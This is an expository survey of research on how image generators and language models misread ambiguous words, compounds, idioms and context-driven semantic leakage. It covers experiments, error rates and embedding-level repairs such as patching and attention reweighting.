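Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tested DALL-E 2 against a basic principle of language. A sentence may be ambiguous, but once a reader has settled on an interpretation, each word has one role in it. In "a fish and a gold ingot", for example, "gold" describes the ingot, so it can't also describe the fish. (Some sentence structures do allow sharing. "A gold fish and ingot" can mean that both are gold.)

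The researchers wrote prompts to provoke violations of this principle and generated 12 pictures from each. For two of the three types of failure, they also wrote control prompts that left out or replaced the word that caused the failure.

| How DALL-E 2 used the word | Example | Prompts | Failure rate | Rate with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As two different objects | a **bat** is flying over a baseball stadium | 17 | 80.3% | No controls |
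| To describe two objects | a fish and a **gold** ingot | 6 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| As an object and to describe another | a **seal** is opening a letter | 10 | 92.5% | 6.6% |

The bat prompt produced both an animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 pictures. With "a seal is opening a letter", the animal held a sealed letter in 10 of 12 pictures, compared with 1 of 12 when "a large water mammal" replaced "a seal" in the prompt.

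With the prompt "a pool and a table", the word "pool" also changed the kind of table in 10 of 12 pictures. This never happened with the control prompt, "a pool and a bar". This is therefore a failure of the third type, in which one word both names one object and describes another.

These rates don't show how often ordinary prompts fail, because the team chose prompts to expose the problem. Of the 17 words in the first group, only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without context. For most of the others, the researchers added context that suited the less common sense without excluding the usual one. DALL-E 2 normally drew "fan" as a cooling device, for example, but "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both a device and a supporter in all 12 pictures. More explicit wording usually prevented the problem, as when "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal.

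DALL-E 2 can draw both meanings of an ambiguous word even when the word isn't in the prompt. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" describes a crane without naming it, and all 12 pictures contained both the bird and the machine. No picture for "A bird and a construction site" contained both. Rassin and colleagues concluded that DALL-E 2 seems to turn the description into a concept before drawing it, and that the two kinds of crane are connected at the concept level.

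The researchers couldn't examine DALL-E 2's components, so they left open whether the encoder or the image model caused it to draw both meanings of a homonym. In preliminary tests, the much smaller DALL-E mini drew only the common meaning of each homonym. Stable Diffusion drew both meanings less often than DALL-E 2, but it also failed to follow many of the prompts. The weaker models may have avoided drawing both meanings only because they used less of the prompt.

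### Adding two meanings together

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, proposed that the encoder represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses and that the image model then draws both. A diffusion model can do this because it removes noise from the whole picture, and nothing in that process requires a single sense. A translation program could start from the same kind of sum, but it has to output one French word for "bat", and that word influences the ones that follow.

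They tested the idea on Stable Diffusion, which also uses CLIP. First they encoded two prompts separately, such as "dog" and "lake", and gave the image model the average:

0.5 × CLIP("dog") + 0.5 × CLIP("lake")

Across nine pairs of words, 41.5% of the pictures contained both things, 55.2% contained only one and 3.3% contained neither. The number of pictures containing both ranged from 22 of 30 for "cat" and "tree" to 5 of 30 for "bear" and "hat". The researchers reported only pairs that had produced both things, so 41.5% isn't a typical rate. Other pairs merged, with "cat" and "dog" producing a hybrid animal, and the average of a completely black cat and a completely white one producing a single black-and-white cat.

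This shows that the image model can draw two things from one mixed encoding, but not that the encoding of "bat" is such a mixture.

### Removing one sense

To test that, White and Cotterell looked for a direction that represented each sense in the embeddings. They wrote sets of three similar sentences, such as "a bat in a box", "a fruit bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a store", and took the embedding of "bat" from each. They then compared the ambiguous sentences with the clear ones to estimate a vector v₁ for the animal and v₂ for the club.

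The edit uses projection, which finds the part of one vector that lies along another:

proj(a, b) = (a·b / b·b) b

Here a·b is the dot product, calculated in the same way as an attention score. To change an embedding v from the animal to the club, they first removed the part of v₂ that overlaps with v₁:

r = v₂ − proj(v₂, v₁)

They then removed everything in v that could be built from v₁ and v₂, written proj_U(v), and added r, rescaled to the length of v₂:

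new v = v − proj_U(v) + (|v₂| / |r|) r

For example, let v = (1, 1, 3), v₁ = (2, 0, 0) and v₂ = (1, 2, 0), where the third number stands for everything unrelated to the two senses. The projection of v₂ onto v₁ is (1, 0, 0), and subtracting it from v₂ leaves r = (0, 2, 0). Rescaling r to the length of v₂, which is √5 or about 2.24, gives (0, 2.24, 0). Removing proj_U(v) = (1, 1, 0) from v leaves (0, 0, 3), and adding the rescaled r gives (0, 2.24, 3). The animal part is gone, the club part is stronger and the rest is unchanged.

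The researchers applied this to 14 prompts that had produced both senses or had varied between them, with 30 pictures for each version. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Embedding of the ambiguous word | Sense 1 only | Sense 2 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 212 | 169 | 26 | 13 |
| Edited towards sense 1 | 369 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Edited towards sense 2 | 24 | 359 | 19 | 18 |

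The edit changed which sense appeared, often by a wide margin. The prompt "A seal on an envelope" never produced a wax seal alone before the edit, but did so in 21 of 30 pictures afterwards. The image model and the other embeddings stayed the same, so this is a narrow repair of the kind described earlier and good evidence that the choice of sense depends partly on the text encoder.

The evidence that a sum of senses causes duplication is weaker. Only 26 of the 420 unedited pictures showed both senses, so a mixed embedding, if there was one, usually led to a single sense. The edit should have removed the unwanted sense from the word, yet 18 or 19 pictures still showed both. "A bat" had never produced both senses, but did in 8 of 30 pictures after the edit towards the club. The unwanted sense may have survived in the embeddings of later tokens, which the edit didn't change.

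The edit also removes one sense and adds the other in a single step. Its success shows that adding the club direction produces clubs, which could happen even if the original embedding did not contain the club sense. The researchers found that embeddings from ambiguous sentences usually had negative dot products with both sense directions, whereas a simple sum of the two senses should normally give positive ones. They called their account a possible explanation and their directions approximations based on a few handwritten sentences, and that caution seems appropriate.

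### How often open models draw both senses

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, measured duplication on a much larger scale. They gave 11 open models 171 homonyms as one-word prompts, with 50 seeds for each word. Crowd workers then marked every listed sense they could see in each picture. At least three people labelled each one, and more were added, up to nine, if they disagreed. A picture counted as a duplicate if the most common answer included more than one sense:

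duplication rate = 100 × duplicate pictures / all pictures

| Model | Two or more senses | No listed sense |
|---|---|---|
| Playground 2.5 | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Kandinsky 3 | 6.1% | 11.9% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| PixArt-Alpha | 5.5% | 29.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 4.5% | 13.7% |
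| PixArt-Sigma | 4.1% | 25.6% |
| SDXL | 3.4% | 28.5% |
| CogView 4 | 2.9% | 25.3% |

A low duplication rate can mean that the model often drew none of the word's listed senses. Counting only pictures that show at least one listed sense raises PixArt-Alpha's rate to 7.8%, about the same as Playground's 7.7%. PixArt-Alpha uses T5, so duplication isn't limited to models that use CLIP. White and Cotterell had suggested that larger models duplicate more because they have room to represent unlikely senses, but Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between duplication and the size of the language or image component.

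Individual words varied widely around the average. Two senses appeared in 57.4% of pictures for "diamond", 2.5% for "crane" and 0.3% for "pool". Some duplicates are hardly mistakes, since a picture of a diamond-shaped gem would show both the shape and the stone. The low figure for "pool" suggests that the pool table in the earlier experiment came from combining "pool" with "table", not from the ambiguity of "pool" alone.

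Without context, the common sense usually won. Across all the models, "bat" produced the animal in 87.3% of pictures, Batman in 38.5% and the baseball bat in none. (A picture could count towards more than one of these.)

The team also tried Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, as an automatic judge, but the human ratings are the better guide. The model agreed with people on about 92% of pictures. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on 95%, because people found no duplication in that share of the pictures.

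### What translation loses

Some image generators translate non-English prompts into English first, which can make a clear word ambiguous. Russian, for example, has different words for a fingernail and a metal nail, but both become "nail" in English.

Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 meanings of 17 such English words by giving Playground 2.5 prompts translated from Russian. On average, 50% of pictures showed another meaning instead of the intended one. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, this share fell to 22%, and duplication fell from 16.5% to 8.9%.

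| Russian word | Intended meaning | English word | Wrong sense, no expansion | Wrong sense, with expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| тростник | cane, the plant | cane | 94% | 0% |
| пружина | metal coil | spring | 100% | 44% |
| гвоздь | metal nail | nail | 100% | 44% |
| ноготь | fingernail | nail | 0% | 34% |
| таблица | chart | table | 100% | 100% |

The 50% average is a poor measure of the image model, because two Russian words translated into the same English prompt produce the same pictures from the same seeds. A picture of a fingernail is right for one word and wrong for the other, so the pair averages 50% whichever sense the generator draws more often. Once the translator has turned both words into "nail", no later component can recover the difference. Expansion helps because it adds context while the meaning is still clear, but it can also make results worse, as the fingernail result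 shows. With "родник", a spring of water, the wrong sense disappeared but duplication rose from 46% to 84%.

### Rewriting an ambiguous prompt

The same team tested expansion on the English words. A language model, Qwen3, expanded each word into a one- or two-sentence prompt for PixArt-Alpha that had to include the original word. According to the human raters, duplication fell only from 5.54% to 5.03%. (The drop was much larger in the automatic judge's ratings, from 9.58% to 5.66%.) The main improvement was in the share of pictures that showed none of the word's listed senses, which fell from 29.7% to 10.7%. Among pictures that showed at least one listed sense, the share with two senses fell from about 7.8% to 5.6%.

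Results varied by word. After prompt expansion, no picture of "seal" showed two senses, but 80% of the pictures of "spring" did. An expanded prompt might describe a water source in a meadow full of spring flowers, and a picture showing both senses would then be correct.

In *Prompt Disambiguation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Na, Kang and Koo (2025) gave the language model more specific instructions. Their system compares the embedding of each word in the prompt with embeddings of its dictionary definitions. If the two best definitions have nearly equal scores, it treats the word as ambiguous. If the best score is also high enough, the system passes that definition to GPT-4.1 nano, which rewrites the prompt to make the sense explicit. "A seal on an envelope" became a description of a wax seal that closes the envelope.

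When the prompt specified the intended sense of a word, the share of SDXL's pictures that showed the sense a person would expect rose from 51% to 81%. The share with another sense fell from 36% to 15%, and the share with both fell from 13% to 4%. The test was small, with ten prompts and ten pictures per prompt, and the researchers labelled the pictures themselves. Still, it showed that SDXL could draw many of the intended senses.

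The method can also introduce errors by choosing the wrong definition. For "a man stuck in a jam", the system chose the fruit preserve definition, the language model described a man trapped in a thick layer of jam, and SDXL drew that scene. The error came entirely from the language components, so an image model that followed prompts better would only have drawn the wrong scene more accurately.

### When people can't tell either

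"A crane in a field" could describe a bird or a machine, and a person would need to know more to choose. White and Cotterell included three similar prompts in their tests of Stable Diffusion. These are the results before any editing, out of 30 pictures each:

| Prompt | Bird | Machine | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a crane | 24 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| a crane by the ocean | 19 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| a crane surrounded by nature | 9 | 16 | 5 | 0 |

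The phrase "surrounded by nature" made the machine more common, though most people would probably expect it to favour the bird. Because CLIP processes text from left to right, "crane" has the same embedding in all three prompts. The change must come from the embeddings of the later tokens and how the image model combines them with "crane".

Neither sense of a word like "crane" is wrong, so accuracy isn't a useful measure. A set of pictures in which some show birds and others show machines would at least let the user choose. A system that rewrites prompts may remove that choice. Na and colleagues gave their system the prompt "Glasses on the table", and it specified drinking glasses, although eyeglasses would have been just as reasonable. Stable Diffusion, given nearly the same prompt, drew only eyeglasses in 21 of 30 pictures and only drinking glasses in 8.

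### Compounds

The usual meanings of "hot" and "dog" don't combine to give the meaning of "hot dog", so the generator has to treat the phrase as a unit and know what it looks like. A common compound like this should be fairly easy, because many captions pair "hot dog" with pictures of sausages in buns. The generator has fewer examples of rare compounds to learn from.

In some compounds, only one word is literal. In *Still a Pain in the Neck* (2019), Shwartz and Dagan give the example of "flea market", where "market" has its normal meaning and "flea" doesn't. They found that contextual embeddings were good at detecting such compounds. But *A Systematic Comparison of English Noun Compound Representations* (2019), discussing their work, notes that an embedding can indicate that a word isn't literal without representing its rarer sense well. An image model would then have evidence against drawing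 a flea but little information about what to draw instead.

Rassin and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 often treated the parts of a compound as separate words. "A basketball near groceries" produced a basket in all 12 pictures, compared with 5 of 12 for "a football near groceries". In all 12 pictures for "an animal alongside a piggy bank", "piggy" affected the animal as well as the bank. DALL-E 2 also made the opposite error, combining separate words into compounds. When a prompt asked for a fish and a gold ingot, the fish looked like a goldfish, and "a pool and a table" produced a pool table. Both errors seem to have come from relying too much on associations between words and too little on whether the prompt joined them.

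### Idioms and comparisons

If a prompt says that someone "told a funny joke to break the ice", an example from the benchmark *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025), the picture shouldn't show broken ice. Early generators usually drew such phrases literally. *Detecting Euphemisms with Literal Descriptions and Visual Imagery* (2022) reports pictures of lunch for "lose one's lunch", which means to vomit. *IRFL* (2023) tested DALL-E and Stable Diffusion on 15 idioms and found that they drew the literal meaning instead of the figurative one. Replacing the idioms with their definitions helped somewhat, so part of the difficulty was understanding the phrase.

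Explaining an idiom doesn't always prevent a literal picture. In *When Meaning Isn't Literal* (2026), GPT-4o used explanations of idioms to write prompts for DALL-E 3. The researchers still had to discard pictures of the sum "9+2=11" for a Hindi idiom that contains those numbers.

Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, tested newer systems on 193 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. One prompt described an island "shaped like a fat dragon standing up", which should produce a picture of an island with no dragon. GPT-5.5 scored each picture from 0 to 3, with higher scores for not showing the comparison as a real object. Only 33.6% of pictures got the top score and 57.9% got 0 or 1, with idioms consistently difficult.

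GPT-Image-2 got the top score on 33.2% of prompts and DALL-E 2 on 32.3%. That gap is surprisingly small for systems released years apart, so the ratings may not separate good generators from poor ones very well. However, when 12 people rated 30 of the pictures, their overall scores closely matched GPT-5.5's.

Ordinary tests of prompt-following can reward this mistake because they check whether the things named in the prompt appear in the image. On a sample of 40 prompts, GPT-Image-2 ranked first of five systems on such a test and fourth on the researchers' own measure.

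The researchers then had a language model identify the figurative phrase and specify what should and shouldn't appear in the image. This raised the average score for avoiding literal objects by 1.08 points, while a general instruction not to add unsupported content made almost no difference. The language model could therefore often work out what belonged in the image, and the generators did better when given that information explicitly.

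A more capable text encoder may not be enough. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used object-detection software to check how often five generators drew the thing a simile mentioned only as a comparison. The software detected it most often for Qwen-Image (61.4%), followed by PixArt (49.5%). Qwen-Image's encoder is a much newer language model than PixArt's T5. The two generators differ in other ways too, but the result fits a suggestion Rassin and colleagues made about DALL-E 2, that systems which follow prompts more closely may also draw more of the words they should only have interpreted.

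## When context overrides a word's plain meaning

Given the prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX can draw a zebra crossing beside a bus station instead of the animal. Researchers call this semantic leakage, where another word in the prompt changes how the system interprets a word whose intended meaning is clear to a human reader.

Words normally affect each other's meaning, so influence alone isn't a fault.

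| Prompt | Influence of the other words | Name for it |
|---|---|---|
| a baseball bat | "Baseball" points to the club | Useful context |
| a crane in a field | "Field" fits both the bird and the machine | Ambiguity |
| a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station | "Bus station" turns the animal into a crossing | Semantic leakage |

### Leakage in text alone

Language models also do this when they generate only text. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a" and got "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave "eucalyptus leaves" as his favourite food. Even the unused literal meaning of an idiom can affect the output. When a prompt said that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day.

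To measure the effect, they wrote 109 test prompts and paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant concept. The control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" was just "His favorite food is". They then used embeddings to measure how similar each completion was to the concept, here "koalas". Each pair gets a score:

s = 1 if the test completion is closer to the concept, 0 if the control completion is closer, 0.5 if they are equal

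The average of these scores is the Leak-Rate. A model that ignored the concept would score about 50%. The team tested 13 models at four temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and used three measures of similarity. These are some of the results:

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
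| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |

If a share L of the completions always moves towards the concept and the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is L + (1 − L)/2, so a Leak-Rate of 76.9% doesn't mean that 76.9% of the completions leaked. For GPT-4o, this gives L = 0.54 on the first measure and 0.70 on the last, so the estimate depends heavily on the similarity measure.

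The Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the versions trained only to predict text, although one of the five differences was not statistically significant. Later training doesn't necessarily remove the leakage. Llama also leaked most when it always chose the most likely token, which suggests that the leaked words were often its most probable output rather than an accident of random sampling.

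"School bus driver" is arguably a reasonable completion. Writers seldom mention that a man likes yellow unless it matters later, so a model trained on their text might be expected to connect the two sentences. The Leak-Rate doesn't show whether the connection is too strong, because it compares the model's completions with and without the concept rather than comparing them to what people would write.

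### Leakage from someone else's preferences

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested a related defence, that the model is building a coherent picture of one person. Its prompts gave the preference to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", where Henry's taste in animals is no evidence of what Michael eats.

They put 246 concepts into this form and into two others in which both sentences were about the same person. Even when the people differed, the concept's presence in the prompt was enough to produce Leak-Rates well above 50% in all nine models, and four of them leaked more than when the people matched.

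The same thing happened with gender stereotypes. The models read about a person who either engaged with something stereotypically male or female ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store") or only came across it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). They then completed a sentence about the person's gender or answered a question about it. When the person only came across a stereotypically female concept, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral control. Across all 124 concepts, coming across the concept shifted the answers 73% as much as engaging with it.

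For four open models, the researchers also measured the probabilities of the next word directly. They calculated

shift = log(P(female) / P(male)) with the concept − log(P(female) / P(male)) without it

and reversed the sign for stereotypically male concepts, so that a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average was 0.81 when the person engaged with the concept and 0.66 when they only came across it. With natural logarithms, these shifts multiply the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 and 1.9.

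The prompts were short, and longer ones would contain other clues that might weaken or strengthen the effect. Eight of the nine were small open models, and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The study shows that leakage continued after GPT-4o, but doesn't give a rate for the strongest models of 2026.

### Drawing one word at a time

Text completions show that leakage happened, but not which word's representation changed. Image generators allow a more direct test, because a researcher can give the image model a single word's embedding and see what it draws. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker et al., 2025) used this method on four open generators: FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.1-dev, which mainly use T5; SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP; and SANA, which uses Gemma.

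They first run the whole prompt through the text encoder, which gives contextual embeddings h₁ to h_N. Separately, they encode a sequence made only of padding tokens, the blanks that fill a prompt to a fixed length, to get p₁ to p_N. They then choose a set S of tokens to keep and replace all the others:

t̃ᵢ = hᵢ if i is in S, and pᵢ otherwise

The image model generates the picture from the resulting list of embeddings. The encoder has already read the full prompt, so each embedding that was kept still contains any information it absorbed from the other words.

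If each word of "a pool by a table" is one token, "pool" is number 2. To see what it contributes, the researcher sets S = {2}, and the image model receives

p₁, h₂, p₃, p₄, p₅

This list has no embedding for "table", yet FLUX.1 Schnell draws a pool table. When h₂ is instead the embedding of "pool" from "a pool by a chair", the model draws a swimming pool. The padding is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from h₂. T5 processes text in both directions, so "table" can change the embedding of "pool" even though "table" comes later.

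### One or two tokens carry the meaning

Kaplan and colleagues applied the method to 1,053 prompts from two standard benchmarks. They divided the prompts into items, meaning words or fixed phrases that express one idea, such as "pelican" or "hot air balloon". They kept 3,891 items that a picture could show. An automatic judge, Qwen2-VL, then checked whether each token could produce its item without the other tokens.

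T5's tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", but only "lic" produced a pelican. "Gate" alone was enough to represent "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers call such tokens representative. In FLUX.1 Schnell, 89% of items had at least one representative token, usually only one or two. Among items with several tokens, 52% of the tokens were not representative.

Which of an item's tokens becomes representative depends partly on whether the model reads text in one direction or both. In Gemma and CLIP, which read in one direction, it is consistently the item's last token, the only one that can take information from all the others. In T5, which reads in both, it can be any of them, and Kaplan and colleagues found no good way to predict which. Neither similarity in spelling nor frequency in training text correlated strongly with which token it was.

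The other tokens seem to be mostly redundant. When the researchers removed them from 339 prompts, the share of pictures that matched the prompt rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. They describe this as a 21% reduction in failures, but it is a net gain of only about 12 prompts. Because the judge is imperfect, this is better evidence that the tokens are unnecessary than that removing them helps. A simple classifier could identify the redundant tokens from their embeddings with 83% accuracy, so there would be no need to draw a picture from each one.

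In SDXL-Turbo, by contrast, 55% of items had no representative token. CLIP adds a token at the end of the prompt, and that token's embedding alone produced a picture matching the whole prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for all the embeddings. Changing one word's embedding may therefore leave its old meaning in the final token. That could explain why White and Cotterell's edits to Stable Diffusion, described earlier, didn't always remove the unwanted sense. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* attributes a similar problem to the same final embeddings, in which a change meant for one object in a picture, such as a new colour, spreads to others.

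### How often one item affects another

If one token carries the meaning of a whole phrase, changing that token can change the whole phrase. To measure how often items in a prompt affect each other, Kaplan and colleagues generated two images of each item, one from its embedding in the full prompt and one from its embedding when encoded alone. They counted a flow of information if another item from the prompt appeared only in the first image. For example, "reflection" might produce a lake when encoded as part of "tree reflection in the lake" but not when encoded alone.

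They found such a flow in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or about 11%. It went from an earlier item to a later one about as often as the reverse, as expected from an encoder that reads in both directions. In SANA, whose encoder reads left to right, the rate was 17%, and the flow went only from earlier words to later ones.

Most of this influence is harmless. Some of it is between words that belong together, such as "old" and "man" in "a portrait of an old man". When the researchers excluded such pairs, only 6.5% of cases showed unintended influence. Sometimes even a direct description had no visible effect on the noun, as in "a green dog", where the embedding of "dog" contained no green that the image model could draw. This fits Spingarn and colleagues' finding that diffusion transformers can attach colours to objects without much help from the encoder.

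The 11% figure isn't very precise. Human raters checked 50 of the cross-item cases, and the judge agreed with them 81% of the time. The test also counts only cases where another item appears. If "zebra" from the bus station prompt produces a crossing but no bus station, its meaning has changed completely, but the case isn't counted.

### Tracing the error to the encoding

The researchers needed prompts that reliably caused changes of meaning. They started with about 30 from Rassin and colleagues and wrote more with GPT-4o's help, such as "2 bishops playing chess", where the bishops should be clergymen. For each new prompt, they replaced one word and checked that the picture changed even though the intended meaning of the affected word had not. Human annotators then kept only the prompts whose meaning they considered fully unambiguous. Finally, the researchers discarded every prompt the model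 had interpreted correctly, which left 110.

One experiment compared two encodings of the affected item in each prompt, one taken from the full prompt and the other from a short phrase with only the item and its modifiers, such as "standing zebra" or "bats fly". In 93% of cases, the encoding from the full prompt produced the wrong meaning, while the one from the short phrase produced the right meaning.

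This is strong evidence that the encoder caused those errors. The image model is the same in both cases. When it draws the item from the full prompt, it doesn't receive the embeddings of the misleading words, so "bus station" can affect the picture only through what the encoder has already added to the embedding of "zebra".

The 93% applies only to prompts that fail, so it doesn't measure how often FLUX misreads ordinary ones. The 110 prompts also aren't fully independent, because some are variations on the same idea. People may disagree about which prompts are clear. Kaplan and colleagues use "a gentleman with a bow in the forest" as a starting point for writing leakage prompts, but elsewhere cite almost the same prompt as an example where context may not settle the meaning.

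### Patching in a clean phrase

The researchers then tested whether replacing the faulty embedding would correct the full picture. For the zebra prompt, the procedure is:

1. Encode the full prompt, "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station".
2. Encode "standing zebra" separately.
3. Put the embeddings from step 2 in place of those for "standing zebra" in the full prompt.
4. Generate the picture from the edited list.

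If cᵢ stands for the embeddings from the short phrase, the image model receives

t̃ᵢ = cᵢ for the tokens of "standing zebra", and hᵢ for all the others

The bus station therefore stays in the picture, and the zebra becomes an animal again. Including "standing" in the short phrase preserves a detail the user asked for.

The two-number example from the first section shows how this works for "a pool by a table". "Pool" began as (2, 1) for water and furniture, and reading "table" changed it to (1.79, 1.11). Patching restores (2, 1). A region of the picture that already looks like water, with the query (2, 0), then gives "pool" a weight of 0.91 and "table" 0.09. The region receives about (1.85, 1.07), compared with (1.62, 1.19) before the patch, so it gets more water and less furniture.

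Kaplan and colleagues compared patching with RAG-Diffusion, a method that assigns each item to a box in the picture and restricts attention to that box. The table shows how many of the 110 prompts produced the wrong meaning.

| Model | No repair | RAG-Diffusion | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

Patching removed about three-quarters of the leakage in FLUX.1-dev and 85% in FLUX.1 Schnell. The success of such a narrow repair is strong evidence that the weakness is inherited. In FLUX, text tokens continue to influence each other inside the image model, so "bus station" could have altered "zebra" there too. The results suggest that it usually didn't, at least not enough to change the animal into a crossing.

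The method needs a person or another program to choose the words for the short phrase. It also works best when the intended meaning is the one the word has by itself. If a prompt mentions a baseball player and, much later, the bat he dropped, encoding "bat" separately would remove the clue that it means a baseball bat. Kaskov and colleagues found that image models given only the word "bat" never drew a baseball bat.

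### Choosing a meaning and removing a stereotype

For ambiguous words, the replacement can come from a phrase that specifies the meaning the user wants. If the prompt is "a crane in the field" and the user chooses the bird, the system encodes a description of the bird and patches that encoding into the position of "crane". In a test on several ambiguous words, this produced the chosen meaning in 95% of cases, according to an automatic judge.

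Context can also introduce a stereotype. Kaplan and colleagues found that "a businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway. The same difference appeared when they generated images from the embedding of "runway" alone, so the encoder had changed the word's meaning according to the person's gender before the image model generated anything. Chen and colleagues found the reverse association in text, where a place changed the model's prediction of a person's gender.

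"Runway" is ambiguous, so neither picture is wrong by itself. The problem is that the meaning shown depends on the person's gender, even though both prompts describe someone in business. When the researchers replaced the prompt's embedding of "runway" with one computed outside the prompt, the businesswoman also appeared at an airport.

This makes the two prompts consistent but not neutral. The airport is only this model's default reading of "runway", so a user who wanted a fashion show would now get the wrong setting. The example is also just a few pictures, so it shows how a stereotype can enter through the encoder but not how often that happens.

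### When an object is missing

In the same study, the encoder isn't responsible for every failure. Some items had no representative token, and 88% of those items were also missing from the image when the image model received all of their tokens. Either the encoder had failed to represent the item, or the image model couldn't draw it.

To distinguish the two, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that turns an embedding into a written description. They inserted the item's embedding into the instruction "describe [item]" and had the complete T5 model write the answer. The complete model includes the decoder, which image generators leave out. GPT-4o then checked the description.

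The description was correct for 67% of the missing items. For example, FLUX failed to draw a tuba, but it was described as an instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. In those cases the encoder had represented the object, which suggests that the image model caused the failure. The description was wrong or incomplete for the other 33%, so the encoder probably contributed to those failures.

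The 67% might overstate how much the image model is at fault. T5's decoder learned to use these embeddings from the start, while the image model learned later, from captioned pictures. Some information could therefore be easy for the decoder to use but hard for the image model, as with the probes discussed earlier. Even so, the contrast with the leakage prompts is large.

### Nano Banana and word order

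Researchers can't replace embeddings in a closed product, so Kaplan and colleagues used pairs of prompts to test Google's Nano Banana. They paired "bats flying above a baseball stadium" with a version that had a football stadium instead. If the football prompt produced animals and the baseball prompt didn't, they counted the baseball prompt as a case of leakage.

Nano Banana leaked on 26% of the 110 prompts. That is far below the rates for FLUX, but the comparison favours Nano Banana. The researchers had selected the prompts because an open model failed on them, and a different model won't fail on all the same ones. They also counted failures more strictly for Nano Banana, ignoring those where it misread both versions of a prompt.

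The leakage rate rose to 42% when the affected word came after the misleading one, and was lower when the affected word came first. This is what one would expect from a left-to-right encoder, where only earlier words can change a word's embedding.

Kaplan and colleagues see this as a sign that the mechanism they found in open models also operates in Nano Banana. That is plausible, but Google hasn't published enough about the system to confirm it. The prompts in the two groups also differed in more than word order. A better test would reverse the order within each prompt and keep everything else the same. The study used the model available at the time, so the result may not apply to Nano Banana 2.

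### Leakage inside the image model

*DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) looks for the problem in the image model instead. It also uses the term "semantic leakage", but in a slightly different sense, to mean features of one object appearing on another. Given "a cow and a horse in a farm", FLUX.1-dev may draw a horse with a cow's ears and mouth. The word "horse" hasn't changed its meaning the way "zebra" did, since the animal is still mostly a horse.

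This blending is most common between things that look alike, such as a horse and a donkey. It differs from the binding errors described earlier, where an attribute named in the prompt may end up on the wrong animal, such as a colour in "a red frog and a blue rabbit". Blending mixes features that aren't named in the prompt, such as the animals' ears in "a cow and a horse".

DeLeaker changes the attention scores while the image model is working. It has three parts:

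- In the early steps, it finds the region for each object by looking for places with unusually high attention to that object's word. A place belongs to the horse if its score is above μ + 0.9σ, where μ is the average score for "horse" and σ is the standard deviation.
- It then blocks attention from each region to the other object's word. It also blocks the strongest connections between the two regions themselves, those more than two standard deviations above average.
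- Finally, it multiplies the scores between each region and its own word by 1.2.

Suppose a region of the horse has a score of 2 for "horse" and 1.5 for "cow", ignoring all other tokens. Softmax gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so "cow" contributes a good deal to the horse. Raising the "horse" score to 2.4 changes the weights to 0.71 and 0.29. Blocking "cow" means setting its score to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero. DeLeaker leaves weaker connections between the regions in place, because the animals may need to touch or look at each other.

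For their tests, Ventura and colleagues collected 1,130 pictures from FLUX.1-dev in which people had confirmed that features were blending. These were also selected failures, mostly of similar animals. On a sample of 60, human raters compared the original picture with the repaired one:

| Method | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Diffusion | 21.4% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Descriptions of each animal added to the prompt | 61.3% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
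| DeLeaker | 67.8% | 25.4% | 6.8% |

DeLeaker's main advantage over longer descriptions was that it seldom made a picture worse. Gemini 1.5, used as an automatic judge, gave less favourable ratings on the larger set of 840 pictures with two animals, rating 55.8% as better and 18.8% as worse. Its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement), mainly because the two differed on the size of a change.

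DeLeaker can't restore an animal that the image model never began to draw, because there is no region for it to strengthen. This limited DeLeaker on prompts with three animals, because one was often missing.

### Can both accounts be right?

Ventura and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. Strengthening the link between each region and its own word helped most, and by itself produced 90% as many major improvements as the full method. Blocking connections between regions added almost nothing, and blocking connections between words slightly worsened the results. They concluded that leakage comes mainly from faulty alignment between text and image, not from weaknesses within either one.

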